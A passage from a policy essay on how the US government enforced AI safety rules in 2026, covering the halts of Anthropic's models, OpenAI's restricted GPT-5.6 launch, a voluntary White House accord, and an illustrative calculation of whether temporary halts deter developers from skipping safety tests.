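OpenAI had earlier limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, around the time of the June order against Anthropic, CNA reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers," but the company complied. Such informal requests are quick and avoid litigation, but they leave no record of what the developer had to do, so other developers can't learn much from them.

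On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises resemble the conditions of a backstop, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke them would lose only some goodwill. The outside audits could still be useful later, because a legislature that wanted to tie an indemnity to them could examine their reports before writing the conditions.

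### How much the record should worry a developer

The events of 2026 give AI developers reason to take the government's power seriously and suggest that even a large developer isn't too important for the government to act against. Officials switched off two leading models within hours, and a court allowed the military to exclude a supplier it had relied on.

The June halt was also long enough to be costly. If the two models had earned $20 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, 18 days without them would have cost about $1 billion. In the invented case, skipping the safety test saves the developer a net $0.7 billion, so a halt of that length would deter it if skipping the test raised the chance of a halt by at least about 70 percentage points.

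Deterrence depends on how much a developer can reduce its risk of punishment by following the rules, and this is the weak point. If officials were 30 percent likely to halt a developer's models whether or not it ran a required test, the possible halt would be a serious business risk but would give the developer no reason to run the test. It might do better to spend the money on lobbying.

Enforcement in 2026 may have followed political favor, but the record doesn't prove it. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department when Commerce halted its models over what it called a minor weakness, and OpenAI avoided a similar order after a real break-in. But Fable was available to the public, while OpenAI's break-in happened during an internal test, and Commerce may have had evidence that it didn't release. Two companies are also too few to establish a pattern. Still, a developer would struggle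 to tell from these events which safety test it must not skip.

Neither action against Anthropic followed a catastrophe. Officials didn't have to choose between ruining the company and paying its victims, and they could undo the June order in a day. The record therefore supports using temporary halts against breaches that haven't yet hurt anyone, but it provides little evidence about whether the same officials would collect $40 billion from a developer after a disaster.

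Commerce could make its next halt a more useful deterrent without waiting for Congress. It could publish what kind of weakness justifies an order and what test a repair has to pass, while withholding the details of the attack. Other developers would then know what to fix, and outsiders could tell whether the department had lifted the order because the model was safer or because someone influential wanted the model back in use.
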